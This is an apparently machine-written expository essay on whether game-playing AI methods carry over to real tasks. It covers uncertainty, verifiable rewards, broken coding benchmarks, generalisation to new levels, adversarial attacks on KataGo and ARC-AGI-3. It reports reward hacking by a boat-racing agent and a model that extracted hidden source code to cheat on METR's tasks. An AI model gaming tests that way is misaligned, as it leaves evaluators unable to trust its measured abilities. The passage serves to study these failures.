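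In poker the chips are the payoffs, but whoever plans a security patrol has to estimate them. Suppose one patrol guards two terminals, and an unopposed attack would do an estimated 3 units of damage at the first and 1 at the second. If the patrol is at the first terminal with probability q, an attacker expects to do 3(1 − q) units of damage there and q at the second. These are equal, at 0.75, when q = 3/4. But if the true figure for the first terminal is 5, the attacker chooses that terminal and expects to do 1.25 units of damage, whereas the right schedule would have kept this to 0.83. The attacker might also choose a target that the calculation leaves out, such as the car park.

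The economist Frank Knight distinguished *risk* from *uncertainty* in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). Under risk, the probabilities are known, either from the structure of the situation, as with dice, or from records of many similar cases, as with fire insurance. Under uncertainty, there is no sound basis for assigning probabilities, often because the situation is too unlike any earlier one. The deal in poker involves only risk, because the contents of the deck are known. Bob knows that half of Alice's hands win, and he needs that figure to work out when to call. Someone buying a company has no comparable way to calculate how many sellers are hiding a serious problem.

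A player can calculate the odds of drawing a card from the deck, but not how often an opponent bluffs. In two-player zero-sum games, a player using an equilibrium strategy doesn't need to know this, because the strategy guarantees a minimum expected result against every opponent. Poker programs therefore handle one important kind of Knightian uncertainty without statistics about the people they face. Pluribus had no such guarantee with six players, and its win does not show where else its methods would work. Negotiations fit the theory even less well, because both sides can gain from an agreement and each has to judge what the other will accept.

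In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage made a related distinction between small and large worlds. In a small world, a person can list every relevant state of affairs and the consequences of every available action, and can plan for all of them in advance. In a large world, some possibilities emerge only later. Savage thought people could not plan even a picnic or a game of chess this completely. Poker is a small world in the sense that the rules determine every possible hand, bet and payoff, although the full list is far too long to work through. Faster computers and better algorithms have largely overcome the problem of length, but they would not help if the list were incomplete.

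Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader, calls the mistake of treating real uncertainty like the odds in a game the *ludic fallacy*, from the Latin for "game". His example in *The Black Swan* (2007) is a casino that controlled its gambling risks carefully. Its largest losses and near-losses came from outside gambling: a tiger that maimed a star performer, a contractor who tried to blow up the building, an employee who for years failed to send required forms to the tax authorities, and the kidnapping of the owner's daughter. The casino had no rules that determined what would follow from such events, whereas Libratus could answer a bet that its designers had left out because the rules of poker determined what would follow from any bet.

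## Clear win conditions and measurable goals

The rules of chess leave no doubt about who won. They define checkmate, and a program can test for it by checking whether the player to move is in check and has no legal move. No later discovery could show that the result was wrong. AlphaZero's *objective function*, the quantity it was trained to maximise, was the result of the game, with +1 for a win.

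Chess players also use less reliable measures. Beginners learn to count a pawn as 1 point, a knight as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9. This count is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity used in place of the real goal. The player with more points is usually winning, but a program trained to maximise points would take a queen even when that allows checkmate on the next move. AlphaZero didn't need the proxy because it could play every game to the end.

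Few goals outside games come with a definition. For a self-driving car, Quanta Magazine suggested an objective that includes delivering the passenger promptly, obeying all laws and "appropriately weighing the value of human life". A clock can measure promptness, but no instrument can measure whether the car weighs human life appropriately. In 2016, Microsoft gave its Twitter chatbot Tay the more measurable objective of engaging people. According to Domingos, Tay learned that racist insults did this best, and Microsoft took it offline in less than a day.

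### Why the goals of games are clear

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Games*, traces this clarity to how people make and play games. He starts from the philosopher Bernard Suits's definition of playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A marathon runner could reach the finish sooner by taxi, but values getting there only within the rules. Because designers invent the goal as well as the obstacles, they can choose a goal that is easy to recognise. In a board game, the goal may be to collect green tokens, which players do eagerly for an evening before putting them back in the bag. The players all want the same thing, whereas people outside games care about different things and have to find ways of living together.

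Nguyen also separates the *goal* of a game, which players aim at while playing, from their *purpose* in playing it. Someone who plays charades so competitively that everyone else is miserable may achieve the goal of winning but not the purpose of having fun. Nguyen would turn down free racquetball lessons because he enjoys playing his spouse only while they are evenly matched. The score in chess therefore matches the goal perfectly, but not necessarily the purpose. A program that beats a child in twelve moves every evening scores +1 each time, even if the parents installed it to help the child enjoy chess. This hardly mattered to AlphaZero's developers, who wanted a program that won.

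Nguyen warns that games can encourage "a fantasy of moral clarity", the expectation that values everywhere should be as clear and uniform as they are in a game. Players can safely adopt a simple goal because they drop it when the game ends, but people who simplify a lasting goal to make it easier to score may end up pursuing a different goal.

### Verifier's law

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei tried to state in general terms how much a clear measure helps. He begins by noting that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku may take an hour to solve and a minute to check. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it benefits people would take years.

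His *verifier's law* has two parts. The first is that a task becomes easier to train AI on in proportion to how easily someone can check the solutions. The second is that AI will solve every solvable task whose solutions are easy to check. How verifiable a task is depends on five conditions:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees which solutions are good.
2. Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
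3. Scale: it is possible to check many solutions at once.
4. Low noise: the result of the check closely follows the quality of the solution.
5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank different solutions to the same problem.

Karpathy offered a shorter test the same year, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025). He asks how far an AI can "practice" a task. The environment must be *resettable* (the AI can start a new attempt), *efficient* (it can make many attempts) and *rewardable* (an automatic process can score each attempt).

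The table applies both tests to winning a game of chess, proving a theorem in Lean, writing an essay and choosing a company's strategy.

| Condition | Chess | Proof in Lean | Essay | Company strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly, since owners and staff may want different things |
| Speed | Yes | Usually | No, someone has to read it | No, results take years |
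| Scale | Yes | Yes | With enough readers | No |
| Low noise | Yes | Yes, for the statement as written | No, readers differ | No, luck and competitors affect results |
| Continuous reward | Over many games | Over many problems | Roughly | Yes, if profit is the measure |
| Resettable | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Efficient | Yes | Yes | To write, but not to judge well | No |
| Rewardable | Yes | Yes | Only by a proxy | Only by a proxy |

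Company strategy offers a more continuous reward than chess, because profit can take many values while a single game has only three possible results. Wei notes that most AI benchmarks also lack a continuous reward, but averaging many pass-or-fail results produces a graded score. A numerical result is therefore little advantage if it arrives years late and depends heavily on luck.

Karpathy's test also includes resetting, which Wei's omits. A company could not be reset even if it learned its results within a second. Wei's test requires the reward to be accurate, but Karpathy's does not. A word counter can score essays automatically, but a program trained on its scores would simply write long ones.

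Wei points out that people can change how a task does on these tests by preparing an answer key or a set of test cases in advance, which can make later checking almost effortless. But he may underestimate how much work checking takes. He says that a website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, but that any layperson can quickly check that it works. A layperson could check that photos appear, but would probably not notice if the site stored passwords insecurely.

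### An empirical law or a definition?

Wei treats the ability to verify solutions as equivalent to the ability to create a reinforcement learning environment. The first part of his law therefore comes close to the claim that reinforcement learning is easiest where people can set it up, which is nearly true by definition. The second part applies only to tasks that are "possible to solve". If AI kept failing at an easily checked task, a defender of the law could reply that the task was impossible, or that AI would solve it later. Wei also predicts, more definitely, that any solvable problem meeting all five conditions will be solved "in the next few years". This prediction could be proved false if there is an independent way to tell which problems are solvable.

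His main evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. However, he also observes that benchmarks that fail the first four conditions tend not to become popular. With few unverifiable benchmarks for comparison, AI's record can't show that verifiable tasks are easier for it to learn. Developers also put more effort into tasks they can measure, which would produce faster progress on those tasks even if they were no easier.

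Nim is a better test. Its results are as easy to check as those of chess, yet Zhou and Riis's program failed to learn the game with seven heaps. This counts against strict proportionality, but a different program might learn Nim, so it doesn't count against the claim that AI will eventually solve such tasks.

Essays also pose a problem for the law, because they fail most of Wei's conditions, yet language models learned to write competent ones largely by imitating human text. Both cases better fit a narrower claim that a program can improve by practice far beyond its examples only if it has a reliable way to tell which attempts were better. AlphaGo Zero's victory over a network that imitated experts supports this claim. So does AlphaEvolve, a Google system that Wei describes as a clever form of guess-and-check. It has worked on problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven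 hexagons with sides of length 1, where a computer can measure each proposal exactly. Developers of language models have used the same principle, and Karpathy, in another passage quoted by Willison (2025), called training on automatically verifiable rewards a major new stage of 2025.

### The boat that never finished

A game can pass Karpathy's test and still reward the wrong behavior. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course, although most people would take the goal to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. The researchers assumed the score would reflect how well the agent raced.

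The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored 20% higher on average than human players. This is *reward hacking*, scoring well on the proxy without achieving the goal behind it. The game could be reset, played many times and scored automatically, but it failed Wei's fourth condition because the score did not closely follow the quality of the racing.

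DeepMind (2020) explains the failure as a mistake in *reward shaping*, which means giving an agent smaller rewards on the way to a goal. Shaping makes learning easier, since an agent that moves at random may never finish a race and get the reward for finishing. It is safe if the rewards are *potential-based*, meaning that the designer gives each state a number, such as the distance covered along the course, and the agent gains or loses points as that number rises or falls. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, a boat that goes in a circle earns nothing overall, because it loses on the way back what it gained on the way out. The designer must still add a reward for finishing.

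CoastRunners illustrates *Goodhart's law*, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975. The law is usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", which is too strong as a general rule. Suppose an engineer tests 1,000 designs, and each score is the design's true quality plus a random error that varies as much as quality does. On average, half of the top design's lead over the mean score comes from quality and half from luck. The score exaggerates how good the design is, but picking the top scorer still tends to give a better design than picking at random.

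Loopholes in a proxy do more damage. Suppose one policy in 1,000 exploits a flaw that earns the highest possible score without doing the task. Someone who tries ten policies at random has about a 1% chance of finding it. Someone who tries 10,000 will almost certainly find it and choose it for its score. Running many trials quickly helps a program learn chess, but it also helps a program find any flaw in a proxy.

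It is very hard to design a proxy without such flaws. *Defining and characterizing reward gaming* calls a pair of reward functions unhackable if improving a policy on one can never make it worse on the other. Suppose three ways of racing earn these rewards:

| Policy | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Race well | 10 | 10 |
| Race badly but hit targets | 9 | 2 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

The proxy and the true reward rank the three policies in the same order, but the proxy can still be hacked if an agent may choose between policies at random. An agent that tosses a coin between racing well and doing nothing averages 5 on both rewards. If it switches to hitting targets, its proxy reward rises to 9 and its true reward falls to 2. The paper proves that once all policies involving chance are allowed, two reward functions that don't rank every policy identically can be unhackable only if one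 of them is constant. Useful unhackable pairs exist for limited sets of policies, such as the three in the table. The theorem proves only that harmful changes exist, and a particular learning program may never make one.

### Software tests that reject correct answers

Programming is among the practical fields most like a game by Wei's standards, because a computer can run a program and test the result. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark released in 2024, contains 500 problems from open-source software projects. The AI system receives a description of a fault and the code from before the fix. It must then change the code so that it passes a set of tests the system cannot see. Three experts reviewed each problem before it entered the benchmark.

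OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these problems, which one of its older models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests required details of a particular solution and so rejected other correct ones. One test looked for a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description didn't mention. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.

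The audit covered only problems that were likely to be faulty, so the figure for the whole benchmark could be much lower. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 problems, or 16% of the 500, on which a good programmer's solution could be rejected. The best systems were already solving 80.9%, so little room remained for honest improvement. Some systems had also seen the answers in training and could pass the tests from memory. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible, and in one case its written reasoning referred to a later version of the software that included the required feature.

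OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated review with a final human check found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers found 249. Some tests were too strict, and others were so lax that incomplete solutions passed. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the whole set, estimates that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable. This is broadly consistent with OpenAI's higher figure, which also counts tasks whose tests are too lax but which can still be solved.

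The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a system that scored 80.3% must have passed broken tasks making up at least a tenth of the benchmark, even if it passed every sound one. Some of those passes may be deserved, because a lax test also accepts correct solutions, but others may not be. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

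### Three scores for the same model

Even with sound tests, someone has to decide which ways of passing them count. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, faced this problem with OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, which eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains as how long people would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It does not measure how long the model can run.

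METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. By cheating it means exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate depended on what METR did with such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
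|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a long task. Three succeed honestly, three fail honestly and four involve cheating. The success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success and 50% if those attempts are excluded. None of these figures measures how often the model would have succeeded without cheating. Excluding the cheating attempts also left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, which helps explain the enormous interval. METR does not consider any of its three estimates a robust measure of the model's abilities. It adds that the wording of instructions can affect how often models cheat, so the result may partly reflect that wording.

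METR's tasks resemble Suits's marathon, in which taking a taxi defeats the point. The testers want to know whether the model can write the program, so they learn little if it finds the answer in a hidden file. In AlphaZero's chess, the simulator offered only legal moves, and every win by legal moves was a real win. METR's model worked in a much less restricted environment, where it could reach the goal in ways the testers had not intended to allow.

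### No measure, a poor measure or no agreement

In all these cases a proxy went wrong, but some goals have no measure at all. Nguyen (2024) observes in *Value Capture* that engineers can make a watch that counts steps but not one that tracks spiritual renewal. Until somebody invents a measure, people have to rely on judgement, which is slow and varies from one judge to another. The essay in the table has this problem, since readers can often recognise a good essay without being able to define a test for it.

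Step counts are a poor measure of fitness, though not a useless one. They omit most of the benefit of rock climbing or paddling a canoe. Nguyen describes a couple who refused to go to the opera on holiday because it involved too few steps. He doesn't object to people using a step counter if they ask themselves every few months whether they feel healthier, and change the target if they don't. OpenAI did something similar when it audited its benchmarks and stopped recommending them. People can make such repairs because they agree on what they want. Everyone who watched the boat circling in the lagoon could see that it wasn't racing, and engineers could recognise a correct program that the tests had rejected.

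Better measurement does not help when people disagree about the goal. Nguyen draws on research by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder into American law schools. Some schools had focused on academic research, others on preparing students for corporate work, and others on serving poor communities nearby. Then US News & World Report began to rank them all by one formula, based mainly on new students' grades and test scores and on how many graduates found jobs. A more accurate formula could not have settled which of these goals a school should pursue.

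The ranking nevertheless reduced the disagreement. Schools that kept to a distinctive mission fell in the ranking and lost donations and applicants, so most of them began to pursue a higher rank instead. Many students also adopted the ranking as their own measure of a good school. Nguyen calls this *value capture*, in which a simplified, external version of a value comes to dominate someone's decisions. The ranking gave law schools something close to the shared score of a game, but only because many of them gave up their original missions.

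## How game-trained agents cope with new levels and changed rules

An agent trained on a game with a clear goal can still struggle when other parts of the game change. A program that has learned Breakout, in which the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks, might face a new arrangement of bricks, a slightly shifted paddle, or a different game. A program for a two-player game might face an opponent unlike any it has practised against. Researchers have tested all four kinds of change, which matter outside games because no two markets or elections are the same.

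### New levels

Researchers used to test most game-playing agents on the same levels they had trained on, so an agent could score well by memorizing what to do. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a game called CoinRun to measure how much agents memorize. A character starts at the far left of each level and has to reach a coin at the far right without touching an obstacle. The coin is the only reward. A program generates the levels, so the researchers could train agents on a fixed set and test them on levels they had never seen. They gave every agent 256 million steps of practice and tried two kinds of network:

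| Training levels | Simple network: known levels solved | Simple network: new levels solved | Deeper network: known levels solved | Deeper network: new levels solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5% | 66.8% | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 1,000 | 95.7% | 72.5% | 97.7% | 84.8% |
| 4,000 | 90.2% | 78.4% | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 89.2% | 87.6% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 90.9% | 90.0% | 98.1% | 98.3% |

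With 100 training levels, the agents almost never failed on a level they knew, but they failed on a third of the new ones. The gap between known and new levels fell below two percentage points at 4,000 training levels with the deeper network and at 16,000 with the simple one. In mazes, an agent that could see only the squares around it still had a gap of 12 points after training on 16,000 levels, and the gap closed only at about 128,000. Replacing some of the agent's moves with random ones helped it on new levels more than the standard remedies for memorization did.

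Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended the test to a set of 16 games called Procgen. Agents needed to train on as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between their performance on those levels and on new ones, and larger networks coped better with new levels. In another experiment, the agents always met the levels in the same order and returned to the first whenever they failed. They became competent at the first several levels of most games, but tests with the levels shuffled showed that they had learned almost nothing they could use elsewhere.

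Chess and Go always start from the same position, but self-play leads to so many different positions that a program can't get far by memorizing them. New situations to train on are harder to find outside games. The United States has had about a dozen recessions since 1945, so a program that learned economic policy from them would have far fewer examples than even the CoinRun agent trained on the fewest levels.

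### Altered rules and appearance

The best-known test of altered games comes from a company called Vicarious, where Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Schema Networks*, trained two kinds of program on Breakout and then changed the game. One was A3C, a leading method of the time, which learns a policy without learning how the game works. The other, a Schema Network, learns small rules of cause and effect, such as what happens when a ball touches the paddle. It then plans by working backwards from a reward to the actions that would produce it. Neither program could practise on the changed games. Their average scores were:

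| Change | A3C, given the screen | A3C, also given object labels | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.6 | 11.1 | 41.4 |
| Wall in the middle of the screen | 9.6 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| Group of bricks that moves after each hit | 6.8 | 6.9 | 21.4 |
| Three balls to juggle and no bricks | −39.4 | −17.5 | −0.1 |

The Schema Network scored 36.3 on ordinary Breakout, so raising the paddle didn't lower its score. Its rules about balls and paddles remained true wherever the paddle was. The experiment doesn't establish that a tiny change destroys a trained agent's skill, though people often cite A3C's score of 0.6 as proof. Kansky and colleagues give no score for A3C on ordinary Breakout, so the size of any drop is unknown. A3C had trained on only 200,000 frames, less than an hour of play at Atari's usual speed, and may have played badly before anyone moved the paddle. The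 researchers also helped the Schema Network by giving it a list of the objects on the screen, and its learning method required a game without chance events.

A later study, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025), measured how agents and people scored on Atari games before and after each change. The researchers made the games easier, or at least no harder, by altering their memory. In one version of Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, the cars stand still. The agents had trained on 200 million frames of the original games, or about 39 days of continuous play. About 130 people recruited online each practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played an altered version for 15.

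People did better on the altered version in 13 of the 15 games. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man, which had a new maze. IMPALA, which coped best of the agents that learned directly from the screen, lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15 games. Agents given a list of objects could ignore changes of colour, but most changes to gameplay still made them perform much worse. Knowing where the objects are therefore explains only part of the Schema Network's adaptability.

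The experiment's design exaggerates the contrast between agents and people. The researchers chose the 15 alterations partly because they expected people to do well on them and most agents did badly. People also played the altered version last, when they had the most practice. On a wider set of about 30 alterations, every type of agent did worse on average, yet IMPALA still scored above expert human players. The experiment is good evidence that agents can fail when a game becomes easier, but weaker evidence of how often they do.

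### Why shortcuts survive training

In Pong, a simple version of table tennis, an agent can play well for the wrong reason. The computer opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so its height is a good guide to the height of the ball. Agents learn to use that paddle to decide where to put their own. To remove this cue, Blüml and colleagues made the opponent stand still whenever the ball was travelling towards the agent. The change doesn't make the game harder for a player who watches the ball.

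Ordinary training can't correct the habit, because it compares policies only by the rewards they earn. Suppose one policy follows the ball and another follows the opponent's paddle. If both cues lead to the same moves in every training game, both policies earn the same reward. The network will learn whichever cue it picks up more easily. Now suppose the opponent stands still in a fraction f of the training games, and that relying on its paddle costs d points in each of them. The shortcut then costs an average of

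f × d

points per game. If f is 2% and d is 20, the cost is 0.4 points, which a program can detect over many games. In a game that never changes, f is zero, so the shortcut costs nothing however long the agent trains.

Training an agent on thousands of generated levels doesn't stop it from learning a shortcut that works in all of them. The coin in CoinRun is always at the far right, so an agent that runs to the right earns the same reward as one that looks for the coin. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on ordinary CoinRun levels and then moved the coin. The agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but they often ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The training levels had varied the obstacles but never the position of the coin.

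### Unfamiliar opponents

In self-play, an opponent's style may vary too little. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for weaknesses in KataGo by training a second program, the adversary, purely to beat it. The adversary started with random play and faced a copy of KataGo that no longer learned. The adversary learned only from its own moves, and its tree search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

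The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game. It trained with 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo, and won 99.9% of games against KataGo's network playing without search. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

A second adversary exposed a deeper fault by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 rounds of search per move, a setting the researchers estimate is much stronger than the best human players. KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games when it used ten million rounds per move, which takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

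Amateurs easily beat this adversary, because it plays Go badly apart from the one trick. The result is a cycle in which KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. We would expect few such cycles among the strongest players from Czarnecki and colleagues' spinning-top picture, but their experiments did not include a program trained to attack one particular opponent.

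People can also use the trick. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned it by studying the adversary's games. Without a computer's help, he won more than 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo program run by someone outside the team. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other people have since repeated the attack against several Go programs. They can copy it because it is a general plan that they can adapt to the position on the board, rather than an exact sequence of moves.

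KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after more training it won 47% of games against a defended version with 4,096 rounds of search. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences: more practice from ring positions, nine alternating rounds of training an attacker and a defender, and a transformer, a different type of network. They trained new attackers against each:

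| Defence | New attack | Defender's rounds of search per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions, December 2023 version | Different ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same | Two-stone "gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Practice from more positions, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
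| Transformer | Adapted ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly lets its opponent capture two stones and then can't capture one in return, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position.

The defences did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' own summary of the project, reports that the first attack in the table won only 27% of games when KataGo used 65,536 rounds of search. The separately trained attacker won just 4% at 4,096 rounds. But the programs trained against attacks did much better against those seen in training than against new ones. The transformer, which had trained only on its own games, lost just 2.5% of games to the original adversary with 512 rounds of search, but far more to the attacker adapted to it, even with much more search. The rings look much alike to a person, and Tseng and colleagues note that a novice can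 easily learn to defend against them.

KataGo's developer had suspected that the problem lay in its convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points. Such a network might learn to judge whether stones are safe by a local rule that could fail on large rings. The transformer's defeat counts against this explanation, and Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a more likely cause. A program playing against itself seldom tries to build and capture such a ring, so it loses few games by misjudging one. The fraction f in the Pong example is then close to zero.

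The attackers had unusual advantages, since they could query the defender's network as often as they liked and the defender never changed during a match. A human champion who lost to this trick would probably recognize it the next time. A company that uses one fixed program to set prices or approve loans gives its customers and rivals much the same opportunity to study it.

### Wholly new games

In 2021 DeepMind introduced XLand, a set of three-dimensional worlds in which a program generates the landscape, objects and goals of each game. DeepMind trained agents on about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds. The agents then made some progress on almost every new game the program generated, excluding impossible ones, and on some games that people had designed, such as hide and seek.

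DeepMind's adaptive agent, AdA, followed in 2023. It gets several attempts at an unfamiliar task and remembers the earlier ones. Some rules, such as which two objects combine to make a third, are hidden, so the agent has to experiment. Its network stays fixed during the test, and only the contents of its memory change. On new tasks written by people, it improved within minutes, about as quickly as human players. It adapted much better than the Atari agents, but all of its tasks, including the new ones, shared the same controls, physics and kinds of goal.

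SIMA 2, which Google DeepMind presented in November 2025, plays commercial video games by looking at the screen and using a virtual keyboard and mouse. It is built on Gemini, Google's large language model, and follows instructions in ordinary language. DeepMind reported that it completed about twice as many tasks as its predecessor and did better in games it hadn't been trained on, including ASKA, a survival game about Vikings. It could also practise in a new game on tasks that Gemini set and scored. Long tasks and precise control remained difficult, and in most tests a person told the agent what to do, so it didn't have to work out the game's goal.

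ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark released in March 2026, removes that help. It comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, and reflects his view that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. It contains 135 small games with no instructions, stated rules or stated goals. Ten people tried each game, and the designers kept only those that at least two of them solved completely at first sight. A system's score depends on how few actions it needs as well as on what it completes. The best models at release scored below 1%, but scores have risen quickly:

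| Model | Standard harness | Harness with the provider's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, the best at release after rescoring | 0.50% | Not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3%, by OpenAI's own test |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | 30.2% | Not given |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The *harness* is the software that connects a model to the game, passing it observations, keeping a record and sending back its actions. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The other version, the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Under the Standard harness, a model that didn't note why an earlier experiment failed may repeat it, so the Standard score partly measures how well a model takes notes.

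The Standard harness allows a fairer comparison between companies, while the Provider Adapter better shows what a model can do with a good memory. In The Decoder, Chollet acknowledges "a potential parity issue" when providers use different settings, but accepts this if the settings and costs are clearly reported. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the 62.7% run cost $26,000 and the 99.9% run cost $19,000. The runs also used different levels of reasoning effort, so the harness may not explain the whole difference.

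A harness can also contain a human's strategy for a particular game, so the official leaderboard excludes custom-built harnesses. The Decoder reports a test in which Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Better memory helps in a different way, because it gives the model no information about the game it is about to play.

Some of the progress on the Standard harness appears to come from better reasoning. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize explains Opus 5's score this way, and that the model translated tasks into algebra and worked out equations for reflections. Opus 5 also solved five games that no model had solved before. But outsiders can't tell how much these models practiced on similar puzzles during training, so the games may be less new to them than to the human testers.

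### Was the training too narrow?

Defenders of reinforcement learning can argue that these failures come from narrow training rather than from the method. An agent that has seen only one version of Breakout has had no training in what a paddle would do elsewhere. CoinRun is strong evidence for this view, because the performance gap between known and new levels shrank from 33 points to almost nothing while the algorithm and reward stayed the same. XLand also supports it, as does OpenAI's robot hand, which learned to handle a real block after practising with many versions of a simulated one.

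Training can also concentrate on the variations an agent finds hardest. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes MAESTRO, a system that chooses levels and opponents together, because an opponent who is easy to beat on most levels may be very hard to beat on one. MAESTRO bases its choice on an estimate of how much better the agent could have done.

This reply fits KataGo less well, because KataGo had practised from many ring positions and still lost to new rings. Nine rounds of attack and defence may have been too few, since CoinRun agents needed thousands of levels. But in Tseng and colleagues' experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defenders, so thousands of rounds would require an enormous amount of computing. More variety in training may eventually remove the weakness, but a person can learn to avoid the same mistake from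 a short explanation.

Designers also have to know what to vary in training, as OpenAI's engineers did with the robot hand. Nobody thought to give KataGo practice with rings until an adversary found that weakness. In politics, even the rules can change partway through. Language models get much of their variety from human text, so nobody has to list the possible changes in advance, and Astra's score suggests that this can prepare a system for games it has not seen. But each ARC-AGI-3 game has few actions and fixed rules, and a system can try again after a mistake.

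## Which parts of science resemble a game

Researchers usually choose a question, propose an answer, test it and judge how much the result matters. A chemist who wants better batteries might decide to improve the electrolyte, propose a compound, make some and measure how well it conducts. The chemist then has to decide whether a small improvement justifies another year's work.

Some of these steps are much more like a game than others. Proposing an answer is the most like choosing a move in Go, because the number of possibilities is vast and a program can produce as many candidates as its computers allow. Testing is like a game when an automatic check gives a quick result. Choosing a question is hardly like a game, because nobody can list the possible questions and it may take years to find out whether one was worth asking. Judging importance has no agreed score, since two experts can accept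 the same result and disagree about whether it matters.

Fields of science differ most in how they test answers:

| Field | Simulator | Cost of a trial | Clear success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal mathematics | Exact, since a proof checker applies the rules | Usually seconds or minutes to check a finished proof | Yes for correctness, no for importance |
| Algorithm design | Exact, since a computer can run the algorithm | Usually seconds to hours of computing | Yes, once someone decides what to measure |
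| Protein structure | Approximate, learned from known structures | Seconds to predict a structure, often years to determine one by experiment | Yes, the distance from the measured structure |
| Materials | Approximate calculations of which crystals are stable | Hours or days to make and measure a sample | Partly, since it can be hard to tell what a sample contains |
| Laboratory biology | Only for parts of a cell | Hours to months | Partly, since an effect in a dish may not occur in a patient |
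| Social science | Rough predictions of survey answers | Days for a survey, years for a policy | Seldom |

### Proofs that a computer can check

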